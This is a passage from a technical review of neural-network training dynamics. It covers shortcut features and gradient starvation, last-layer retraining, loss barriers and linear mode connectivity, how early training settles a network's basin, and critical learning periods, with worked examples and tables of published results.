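Outside those tasks, the case for merging is weaker than the commenter allowed. The later circuits reused working parts, such as a layer that matches and copies or a lookup for single facts, but these parts were already general and had not formed by merging many stored answers. The agreement circuit became more compact between steps 8,000 and 18,000, mainly by losing neurons rather than by merging them. All 21 of its neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 that Yao and colleagues identified at step 8,000.

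## Shortcut features that outlast the learning of better ones

Many early solutions rely on something other than a lookup table, such as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the task is about. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing photographs of water birds and land birds on photographs of water or land. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a network can score about 95% on them by telling water from land. Researchers call the bird the core feature.

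A shortcut can use very little weight, unlike a lookup table, because a single cue covers most of the training set. The sign circuit of Chughtai and colleagues also uses little weight, but a shortcut, unlike that circuit, sometimes disagrees with the correct answer. Once the network has learned the core feature, the shortcut still lowers the loss on most examples but raises it on the rest.

### Gradient starvation

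A shortcut can also hold back the core feature. Suppose a network classifies 100 images using the bird, which always indicates the right answer, and the background, which indicates the right answer in 95 of them. Each feature has a strength, which adds to the correct answer's lead when the feature is right and subtracts from it when the feature is wrong. Under the usual loss, each image's contribution to the weight update is proportional to its error, 1/(1 + e^*m*), where *m* is the correct answer's lead.

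1. At the start both strengths are zero and every image has an error of 0.5. The total pull toward using the bird is 50.
2. Suppose the network picks up the background first. Used alone, the background lowers the loss most at a strength of 2.94. The error is then 0.05 on the 95 matching images and 0.95 on the five mismatched ones. The pull toward the bird has dropped to 9.5, and half of it comes from those five images.
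3. If all 100 backgrounds match, nothing stops the background's strength from growing. The pull toward the bird is 0.67 when that strength reaches 5, and 0.005 when it reaches 10.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) analysed the effect in very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in their weights. They showed that when two features overlap in the examples they help to classify, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. Their result describes the end point of training with weight decay, so longer training would not remove the effect.

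Pezeshki and colleagues saw the same thing in a small network trained to separate two curved groups of points. When a tiny gap between the groups let a nearly vertical line separate them, the network used only horizontal position, although a curved boundary would have stayed further from the points. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not make it use vertical position as well. The researchers compare this to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows already fits the book perfectly, so the loss provides almost no gradient for learning chess.

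The numerical example assumed that the network learns the background first. This would not happen if the two features were equally strong in the input, because the mismatched images reduce the initial pull toward the background to 45. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for very wide networks. If a shortcut is right on a fraction α of examples, the network learns it faster than the core feature when the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. When α is 95%, the shortcut has to be about 11% stronger, and a background that fills most of the picture can easily meet that requirement.

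### Networks that learn both

Starvation slows the learning of the core feature but doesn't always prevent it. In the example, the five mismatched images keep strengthening the bird feature until the network classifies all 100 images correctly. They also weaken the background feature, but only from 2.94 to about 1.47. At that strength, their effect on the background feature balances that of the 95 matching images, however strong the bird feature becomes. Enough weight decay to hold the bird feature's strength at 5 would lower the background's only to about 1.2. The loss is therefore lowest when the network retains the shortcut, even though the bird feature has superseded it.

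LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, found something similar in a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs are strings of 1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ, while the third value is a shortcut that agrees with the label on most examples. They proved that if counterexamples to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the strings get longer, the trained network follows the shortcut on almost all inputs, including almost all of those where it gives the wrong label. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

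LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, with a fixed share of counterexamples, the network eventually learns the rule but the shortcut "is not forgotten". The rule and the shortcut occupy separate parts of the network. However, they trained without weight decay, so the shortcut may have survived partly because nothing was shrinking its weights.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) provide the best-known evidence from images in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird at different rates, then tested them with the original backgrounds and with plain grey ones. Accuracy here means accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as land birds on water.

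| Training images | Accuracy with backgrounds | Accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the birds did badly when the background didn't match, yet it recognized birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. Its scores were close to the sum of the scores it gave to the bird alone and the background alone. Both features therefore contributed to each answer, much as a memorized table and a general rule can both contribute to the scores of a network that does modular addition.

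These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have learned to recognize birds beforehand. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks from scratch on images with an easy half, which showed a 0 or a 1 and served as the shortcut, and a hard half. When the shortcut always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on images where it didn't match. The researchers could still decode the hard half from the networks' activations with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the shortcut didn't match the label on even 1% of the training images, they could decode the hard half accurately in all three cases.

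Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer of ordinary trained networks and trained a new one on a small set of images in which the shortcut did not predict the label. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The earlier layers did not change, so they still compute whatever they did about the background, and the new last layer can at most ignore it.

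Retraining the last layer does not always stop a network from relying on shortcuts. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves networks susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit in ImageNet networks, which tend to recognize objects by texture instead of shape. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture evidently lies in the earlier layers.

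Pezeshki and colleagues instead changed the training, replacing weight decay with a penalty on large scores. The penalty keeps the shortcut from driving errors close to zero, so some signal remains for learning other features. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label on 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. When they erased the digits and left only the colours, networks trained with and without the penalty both had 9.4% accuracy, so both had learned the colour. The penalized network was much less confident in it, which allowed the digit's shape to override it. The researchers chose their settings using the test data, so the gain is probably overstated.

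### What learning order leaves behind

Easy features can stay prominent inside a network even when they have no advantage in the task. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of the same 32 inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations. This amount kept growing while the networks were learning the hard property.

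To separate the effects of learning order and difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the hard property first, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. But there are more ways to encode the hard property than the easy one, and a network may represent its ingredients instead of the final answer. When they counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard property first but remained large in networks that had learned both together. Learning order therefore explains part of the difference.

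The effect is common but not universal. In one experiment, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they had learned colour sooner. *Representation biases* (2025) points to similar biases in larger models trained on more realistic data. In all of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the network still needed the easy feature for a separate output, so the results show how early learning shapes activations but don't show that a superseded circuit survives.

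### Shortcuts that belong to the best fit

A shortcut can also dominate a finished network for reasons unrelated to what the network learned first. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the neural tangent kernel to study shortcuts. The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another, and its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the examples. A very wide network trained with squared error learns each pattern independently, at a speed proportional to a number called the pattern's eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the error in the first pattern falls to about a thousandth of its starting value by the time the error in the second has halved. Shortcuts correspond to patterns with large eigenvalues because many examples share them.

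Speed alone cannot explain persistence, since the slower patterns eventually catch up on the training data. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculated how heavily a linear network relies on each feature once training has converged. In their simplest case, the data form clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, and the weight on a cluster's direction has size

π*r*/(σ² + π*r*²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *r* is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average spread within clusters. Take two clusters with 95% and 5% of the data, and set *r* to 1. If the spread is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. If it is 1, they are 0.49 and 0.05, so the direction of the large cluster counts about ten times as much. With widely scattered data, the small cluster contributes too little to the total error to earn a large weight.

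This weighting is a property of the best linear fit to the data. A network that learned the small cluster first would end up with the same weights, so a dominant shortcut is not necessarily left over from early training. The calculation also shows that a penalty on large scores has a limited effect. As the penalty gets stronger, the network's decisions approach those it would make under squared error, which still favor the shortcut.

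Lim and colleagues checked their account on a ResNet and found that shortcut labels aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes the better alignment less surprising.

### Whether weight decay removes shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that weight decay does eventually make networks abandon shortcuts, just as it makes them abandon lookup tables. They assume that a solution based on a shortcut has a larger norm than one based on core features. Weight decay then moves the network from the first to the second after a delay proportional to

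(1/(ηλ)) × log(*V*_shortcut/*V*_core)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and each *V* is a squared norm. They predict three regimes. Under weak decay the shortcut persists, under intermediate decay the network switches late, and under strong decay it learns little.

The assumption that the shortcut has a larger norm than the core solution is doubtful for a simple cue, and Truong and Truong are inconsistent about it. They define the shortcut as having the larger norm, but give it the smaller one when they explain why networks find shortcuts first and when they discuss language models. In their proof, they also calculate only how long the norm takes to shrink to the level of the core solution. They do not show that the network has changed features by then.

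The main experiment added coloured borders to the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The border's colour indicated the correct class in 95% of training images, and the test images had no borders.

| Weight decay | Norm during training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.001–0.01) | Grows | 58–69% |
| Intermediate (0.05–0.3) | Peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
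| Strong (0.5–1.0) | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

Accuracy is highest under weak decay, but it should be highest in the middle row if intermediate decay made the network switch to core features. Truong and Truong nevertheless report a peak in the middle in one caption. The delay law failed too, since the measured and predicted delays had a correlation of −0.43. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group stayed between about 7% and 9% at every strength of decay, so the network never stopped relying on the background. Truong and Truong attribute these failures to shortcut and core features not separating cleanly by norm. If so, the theory does not cover the kind of shortcut that matters most in practice.

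Some of their other results suggest that moderate decay can help a network learn core features. In a larger network, a ResNet with 11 million weights, accuracy without borders peaked at 69.8% under intermediate decay, compared with 60.0% under weaker decay and 49.5% under stronger decay. With BatchNorm, the peak was 78.1%. With GroupNorm, a different normalization method, accuracy reached only 50.5%, even though the network's norm fell by 67%, about as much as with BatchNorm. A falling norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a shortcut has gone.

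### When a shortcut goes

The share of counterexamples in the training data matters more than weight decay. When Truong and Truong varied how often the border gave the right class, accuracy without borders changed as follows:

| Border is right | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| Always | 10.2%, about what guessing achieves |

However, their measure of reliance on the border was 0.7 at both 80% and 95%. With more counterexamples, the network learned the photographs much better but apparently kept using the border.

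The two-feature example suggests why. Once the network has learned the core feature, the shortcut's strength settles at half the logarithm of the odds that it is right. This is 1.47 for a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, 0.69 at 80%, and zero only at 50%, where the shortcut carries no information about the label. Counterexamples therefore weaken a shortcut gradually, and a modest number can be enough for the core feature to decide every answer while the shortcut is still active.

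The training method affects how much the network learns from the counterexamples it has. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across many datasets and types of network. They attribute this to the network's confident mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails. In the two-feature example, this could happen if the background's strength overshoots from 2.94 to 5 before the network has learned the bird. The five mismatched images would then supply 89% of the gradient that strengthens the bird feature, instead of half.

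Random variation between training steps may also help. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat each training example as a player that pushes the network toward either the core feature or the shortcut. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. They prove that the shortcut strategy eventually takes over when every step uses the whole training set, but that the core strategy can take over when each step uses a small random batch.

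The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the two features already occupy separate parts of the network. The supporting experiment is also weak. On coloured digits, small batches raised test accuracy from 97.10% to 98.06%, but colour predicted the label in the test images too, so we can infer little about reliance on colour from the gain. Li and colleagues also examined the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier and found three that encoded the digit and one that still encoded the colour.

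Li and colleagues also warn that if a network learns a lot about a shortcut early in training, it may be very hard to stop it from relying on that shortcut later. Counterexamples introduced late in training may then reduce this reliance less than the same examples would have at the start. Some fine-tuned models do keep using a cue after training on data meant to correct this.

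## The case for lock-in: how early a network's solution is settled

When a fine-tuned network keeps using a misleading cue, the simplest explanation is that the circuit for the cue is still active. Another explanation, from the lock-in view, is that early training brought the network into a basin where all the easily reachable solutions use that cue, even if none of the early circuits survives.

### The loss barrier between two networks

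To test this view, researchers need to know whether two networks are in the same basin. They usually find out by mixing weights. If *A* and *B* are the weights of two trained networks of the same shape, then α × *A* + (1 − α) × *B* is also a network, for any α between 0 and 1. As α goes from 1 to 0, these mixtures trace a straight line through weight space from *A* to *B*. The loss barrier is the largest value along that line of

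*L*(α × *A* + (1 − α) × *B*) − [α × *L*(*A*) + (1 − α) × *L*(*B*)]

where *L* is the loss. The part in square brackets is the average of the two networks' own losses, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected, a property known as linear mode connectivity. Researchers generally take this to mean that the two share a basin.

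A tiny network shows how a barrier arises. It should output the absolute value of its input, so 1 and −1 should both give 1. Each of its two neurons multiplies the input by a weight and outputs zero if the result is negative, and the network adds their outputs. Network *A* has the weights 1 and −1, so its first neuron handles positive inputs and its second handles negative ones. Network *B* has the weights −1 and 1. Both networks are always right. A quarter of the way from *A* to *B*, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so the output for either input is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. Halfway, both weights are zero, so the output is zero and the squared error is 1. The barrier is therefore 1 even though *A* and *B* compute the same function with their neurons swapped, so a barrier does not by itself show that two networks work differently.

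### Splitting a network partway through training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used barriers to find when a network's basin is settled. They trained an image classifier for *k* steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then measured the share of images misclassified by mixtures of the two trained copies at 30 points along the line between them. They called the network stable if this error rose less than two percentage points above the average error of the two copies.

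When they split the networks before any training, only the smallest one was stable. For all the others, the error rose to the level of random guessing somewhere along the line. A fairly short period of shared training removed the barrier:

| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
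| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the split points Frankle and colleagues tried. When the larger networks' solutions count as settled therefore depends on whether error is measured on test or training images.

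Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could make them look stable. To rule this out, the researchers trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, whatever the value of *k*, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were the same as before.

They also connected stability to pruning. They trained a network to the end, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their values at step *k*, and trained again. When they kept 17% of ResNet-20's weights and reset them to their random starting values, the network lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. It reached full accuracy when they reset the weights to values from early in training instead. Pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. Early weights thus contain enough structure to lead a much smaller network to a good solution, although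 the researchers needed the finished network to know which weights to keep.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the splitting experiment with a deeper ResNet on the CIFAR-100 image dataset and again finds that the barrier shrinks as the split comes later. It also measures how sharply the loss curves along the line between the two networks, and reports that changes in curvature matter more relative to the barrier late in training. Noisy training may therefore rarely follow a path between two networks even when the loss barely changes along it.

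### The first few passes through the data

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied what else changes before a network settles into a basin. They split ResNet-20's training into copies at many points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that the barrier between copies nearly vanished if the split came after two or three of the 200 passes through the data. This roughly agrees with Frankle and colleagues, whose 2,000 steps amount to about five passes.

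Fort and colleagues also tracked the neural tangent kernel, the measure of influence between examples that Lim and colleagues used to study shortcuts. The kernel changed quickly at first, then slowed to a steady pace at about the time the barrier disappeared. To measure how much the network had learned by a given point, they replaced it with a linear approximation based on its kernel at that point and trained only the approximation from then on. An approximation from the third or fourth pass made about a third as many errors as one from the start, but the approximation did not match the full network until between passes 30 and 90. The network's basin was therefore settled long before the network finished learning useful features.

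Networks in the same basin can still give different answers. Copies that split after the barrier had vanished disagreed on some test images, though less the later they split. The disagreement also shrank with later splits at a constant learning rate, so smaller training steps late in the run do not explain the trend.

At the start of the open period, a network is extremely sensitive to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a ResNet-20, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order, so that any difference between them came from the alteration. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks. The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the network's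 initial weights to produce any barrier.

Larger batches, slower learning-rate warmup and a wide, shallow architecture all made the networks less sensitive. Weight decay, which removes superseded circuits, made them more sensitive, so it may also slightly prolong the period in which a network's basin can change. Even a wide, shallow network with slow warmup remained sensitive at the very start of training.

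All these experiments change the order of the examples or slightly change the weights, but keep the same training set, so they do not show that a network would stay in its basin if the data changed. Changing the data can move a trained network a long way. When Varma and colleagues cut the training set of networks that had learned a general rule for modular addition, the networks lost the rule.

### Text classifiers that settle on different strategies

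Lock-in would matter little if every basin contained the same solution. The best evidence that basins can differ comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune to classify text. Within each task, all the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and, for two of the three tasks, the starting weights of a new final layer.

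In the main task, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. A common shortcut is to say yes whenever the two contain the same words. The researchers measured how much the model relied on this shortcut with pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", where it gives the wrong answer.

They mixed the weights of every pair among 100 fine-tuned models and recorded the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. They used only ordinary MNLI examples for this, yet the models fell into two clusters that behaved differently on the special pairs:

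| Task | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy on ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | Accuracy where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions | F1 score on ordinary examples | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Duplicate questions | F1 score on questions with scrambled words | 0.436 | 0.424 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster treated a sentence more or less as an unordered set of words. Models in the larger cluster made more use of grammar but also relied on shortcuts. They scored 30.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and did worse on pairs where the second sentence is a grammatical phrase taken from the first. The two basins seem to hold different shortcuts, and neither seems to hold a correct rule.

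The other tasks give weaker evidence. In the second, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the clusters differ more clearly on ordinary examples than on scrambled ones, so they may reflect how good the models are overall more than which strategy they use. In the third, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models was disconnected from all the others. It outperformed them on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but a single model is limited evidence.

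To see whether the weaker models just needed more training, Juneja and colleagues compared the duplicate-question models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the weaker cluster drifted toward the stronger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Some models are therefore more firmly settled in their cluster than others, and a model's position partway through fine-tuning is a fair guide to where it will end.

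Pretraining also did not fully settle which solution these models reached. They shared all their pretrained weights but still ended up in different basins, whereas earlier work on images had found that networks fine-tuned from the same weights stay connected. Longer pretraining does not consistently keep models in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters with RoBERTa, a BERT-like model with longer pretraining, but its barriers were about as large. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from different points in pretraining, and on two tasks the barriers were largest when they started from the final point.

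*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes pretraining as creating a "basic capability basin", a region around one model where changes to the weights barely affect its abilities. "Basin" in this sense does not imply that separate runs end in the same place.

### Leaving the basin to lose a cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested more directly whether a basin keeps a network relying on a cue. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the box's position indicated the correct class. They trained networks on these images, then fine-tuned them at various learning rates on photographs without boxes.

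With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept using the box whenever one was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network no longer used the box. A barrier also appeared at every learning rate if every original image had contained a correct box. Those networks had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so fine-tuning had to build a new solution.

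The researchers then designed a fine-tuning method that forces the network out of its basin. It adds a penalty unless the mixtures of the old and new weights have a high loss on images with boxes. A further term encourages the network to represent a class in the same way with and without the box. They compared it with other methods on networks whose original training data had boxes in 60% of the images, using 2,500 photographs without boxes for fine-tuning:

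| Method | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with a randomly placed box | Answers that follow the box when the photograph is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Forcing a barrier | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best accuracy on clean photographs, so testing only on those would not reveal that the shortcut was still in use. Last-layer retraining, which had worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues on Waterbirds, left much of the reliance on the shortcut in place. Forcing a barrier reduced that reliance to about the level of chance. However, removing either of the two added terms made the method worse, so leaving the basin explained only part of its success. The method helped less on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 36.4% with a random box and 42.7% without one.

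From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks cannot be linearly connected, even after their neurons are reordered, they must rely on different features of the input. They show this holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer. They do not claim the converse, and in principle two networks that use different features can be linearly connected if the features are about equally complex.

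Basins are also less separate than the word suggests. Lubana and colleagues connected a network that used the box to one that did not with a simple curved path along which accuracy stayed high. Juneja and colleagues found similar paths between their clusters. Ordinary training doesn't follow such paths because moving along them doesn't lower the loss, but a large learning rate or a suitable penalty can still move a network out of its basin.

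### Whether reordering the neurons removes the barriers

In the two-neuron example, swapping the neurons of *B* turns it into *A* and the barrier disappears. Larger networks have an enormous number of such rearrangements. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes an earlier conjecture that most pairs of networks from ordinary training would be linearly connected if the neurons of one were reordered to match the other. If that is right, early training may settle only which neuron does which job, while every run finds essentially the same solution.

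Matching algorithms pair neurons that have similar weights or respond similarly to the same inputs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) recounts that matching had already connected independently trained networks of simple designs and, under some conditions, image networks such as VGGs and ResNets. Matching is easier in wider networks and may even be unnecessary. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that mixtures of two networks improve steadily as the networks get wider, and eventually perform as well as the originals without any reordering of neurons.

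Reordering neurons is often not enough to align two transformers, because their internal activations can also be rotated or rescaled without changing any output, as long as the next weights compensate. When Theus and colleagues allowed for these changes, they found low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, adjusted both networks at once to minimize the loss along the line between them. The barrier was nearly zero for language models with 160 million weights and small for models with more than a billion. Mixtures of two large vision transformers stayed above 69% accuracy on ImageNet all along the line.

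So a large barrier between separately trained networks is weak evidence that they found different solutions. But most of the networks behind the case for lock-in began as copies of one another. Their neurons started in the same order, so a barrier between them is harder to explain by relabelling. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the neurons in their altered copies, and it did not lower the barriers at all. When Juneja and colleagues matched neurons within BERT's attention heads, the algorithm left every neuron where it was. Lubana and colleagues could not connect networks that used the box to networks that didn't, with or without reordering.

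Better matching might still lower some of these barriers, because Juneja and colleagues did not use the rotations and rescalings that later proved important for transformers. But these changes leave all of a network's answers the same, so they can't explain why one cluster of models scores 30.1% and the other 9.6% on the same sentences. The clusters would still differ in strategy even if the barrier between them turned out to be an artefact.

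### A lasting displacement without a lasting circuit

The evidence on language-model pretraining is more limited. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each, in groups that shared a random seed. At step 200 of 9,536, about 2% of the way through training, they replaced one of the 256 stretches of text in the batch and kept everything else identical within each group. At the end of training, the barrier between an altered model and its unaltered counterpart averaged 0.15, compared with 4.93 between models with different seeds.

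This suggests that, by 2% of training, one odd example could no longer send the model to a different basin. The test was easier than Frankle and colleagues' because the twins saw the same text in the same order for the rest of training. The large barrier between models trained from different seeds may also be mostly relabelling, since their internal representations were very similar after allowing for a rotation.

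Other studies of pretraining offer less direct evidence about lock-in. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that models begin in sharp regions, where a small step can change the loss a lot, and move toward flatter ones. This could help explain why early disturbances have the largest effects. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that Pythia models passed through the same sequence of phases whether their text came in random order or in one of three orders based on linguistic measures. The kind of text seems to matter more than its order. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that models fitted English worse if the first half of their training had used code, mathematics or another language.

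Speck and Shepard's models also show why a shared basin is not evidence that an early circuit survives. In two of the three altered versions, the new text contained a short passage of ordinary prose. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than models that had not, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect any advantage, so the models had lost what they learned about the passage while staying in the same basin.

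The barrier could not have shown this, because it compares two finished networks with each other, not with their earlier versions. If both copies drop the same circuit after a split, they can still end up linearly connected. The distance between weights is no better a guide. The altered models ended 44% as far from their twins as models with different seeds were from each other, and almost all of that gap had opened by the middle of training. A single early example had permanently changed the final weights, but by about the same amount whether the new passage was prose or random characters.

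## Critical learning periods, warm starts and loss of plasticity

Some early training lowers a network's final performance, even when the network then trains for a long time on good data. An early circuit may have survived and be interfering. Or the network may have lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, without any particular old circuit being the cause.

### Blurred images early in training

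Animals have critical periods, stretches of early life in which a temporary defect does permanent damage. A kitten whose eye stays covered early on never regains normal sight in it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For the first part of training, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 more passes, however long the blur had lasted.

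If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the extra training did not make up for it. The final error was up to three times that of a network that had seen only sharp images. The researchers also blurred the images for 40 passes, starting at different points. The blur did the most harm at around pass 30, when accuracy normally rises fast, and almost none late in training.

The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer, so a falling learning rate does not fully explain it. The falling rate could still contribute, because the schedule cut it by 3% per pass, to about 5% of its starting value by pass 100, and a network that first saw sharp images at that point could hardly change.

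Turning the images upside down early in training, or shuffling the labels, did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did some, but less than blurring them. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from what the network learns, not just from lost training time. The network can build a working solution from the coarse shapes in blurred images, but it learns nothing about images from noise.

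To see what changed inside the network, Achille and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights would alter the network's predictions. They summed it over all the weights:

total Fisher information = average of ‖∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)‖²

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the network gives to answer *y* for image *x*. The gradient is with respect to the weights, and the average is over the images and over answers drawn from the network's own predictions. The total rose quickly early in training, then fell as accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same time.

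In a normal network, most of the information was in the middle layers. In a network trained on blurred images until epoch 100, most of it was in the upper layers, and it stayed there after training switched to sharp images. When the blur ended sooner, some of the information moved back to the middle layers.

These measurements suggest that part of an early solution may have survived. Total Fisher information also stayed high in the impaired networks, and Achille and colleagues attribute this to the networks having memorized labels case by case. But Fisher information shows which weights matter, not what they compute, so an ablation would be needed to show that the upper layers still held those memorized answers.

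The damage grew smoothly with the time spent training on blurred images. Achille and colleagues suggest that learning takes the network through narrow, sharply curved regions of the loss landscape, and that the network cannot easily reorganize once it is past them. They argue that getting stuck in a bad basin would not explain the gradual increase in damage, because a network would either escape the basin or not.

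### Two pathways competing for one feature

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) analyzes a network that has two pathways, like two eyes, and adds their outputs. The network is simple enough to work out the competition between the pathways exactly. The researchers stopped one pathway, B, from learning for a while and then let it learn again.

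Suppose that a pathway has *D* layers of equal strength. Its contribution *K* to a feature then grows at a rate proportional to

*K*^(2 − 2/*D*) × (*S* − *K*_A − *K*_B)

where *S* is the total strength that the data call for. The second factor is the same for both pathways, so the first determines how they share the feature. Take *S* = 10, and suppose that A's contribution has reached 1 by the time B, still at 0.01, starts to learn. Solving the equation gives:

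| Layers in each pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.014 |

With one layer, the pathways grow equally fast and the head start hardly matters. With two layers, their ratio stays at 100 to 1, and with three it increases. Once the contributions add up to 10, the second factor is zero and B stops growing. Achille and colleagues had also found that blur impaired deeper networks more.

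Blocking B late in training had no effect, because both pathways had already learned the features. Blocking it midway affected only the features the network had not yet learned.

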